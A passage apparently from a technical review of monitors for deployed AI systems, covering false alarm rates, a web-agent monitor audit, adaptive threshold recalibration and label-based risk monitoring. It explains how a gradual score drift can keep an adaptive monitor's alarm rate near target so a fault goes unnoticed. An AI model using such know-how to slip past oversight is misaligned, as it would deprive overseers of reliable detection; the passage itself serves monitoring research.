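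The last-token monitor's 18.7% false alarm rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a rate this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Adding text features raised the rate to 20%. The test used different user tasks from the calibration set, which may have been enough to break exchangeability even though the model, code and thresholds stayed the same. For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration. A 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 29, so the monitor had no threshold.

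The audit also found that improving AUROC can be the wrong goal. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor solely to improve detection at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the false positive rate limited to 10%, it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at a 5% limit failed.

### Recalibrating as traffic drifts

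A monitor can keep its false alarm rate on target by adjusting the threshold after every case. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studies the rule

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(a_t - \alpha)$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $a_t$ is 1 if case $t$ sets off an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the changes over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}$$

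As long as the threshold stays within fixed limits, the alarm rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of scores, exchangeable or not. But it also approaches $\alpha$ when every case is anomalous.

Suppose $\alpha = 1\%$, $\eta = 0.01$, and normal scores follow a standard Gaussian. If a fault suddenly raises all scores by 1, the alarm rate jumps to about 9%, then returns to 1% as the threshold catches up, with about 100 extra alarms in total. If scores rise by the same amount gradually over 100,000 cases, there are still about 100 extra alarms, but the alarm rate is only 1.1%, which an operator could easily overlook. By the end, the threshold has adapted to the faulty scores.

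A better test cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to $v$ per case in either direction. If harmless drift lowers scores by $v$ while a fault raises them by $2v$, the net rise of $v$ is indistinguishable from harmless drift. Atarmla uses this argument to show that no test, including a sequential one, can guarantee a detection rate for such a fault that is higher than its false alarm rate.

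One precaution is to keep a fixed monitor running alongside the adaptive one. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared the two approaches on a system that returns a set of possible answers to each multiple-choice question. After a harmful change in the questions, the adaptive method kept its miss rate at 10.7%, close to its 10% target, by including nearly nine of the ten options in each set. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose to 48.6%, which set off a sequential alarm.

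Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble current traffic. Prinster and colleagues use this weighting to adapt to mild changes while still raising an alarm for severe ones. Each weight is the ratio of a case's density in current traffic to its density in the calibration data, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Leong found that for three of four safety classifiers, the estimator separated old and new embeddings perfectly and gave every calibration case the minimum weight. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift where Leong measured its effect.

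Labels can show whether a change is harmful, which unlabelled scores cannot. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with a second model's judgements to track how often a question-answering model is wrong. In one test, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a method without the second model's judgements. Such a monitor needs reviewers who can recognise the failure.
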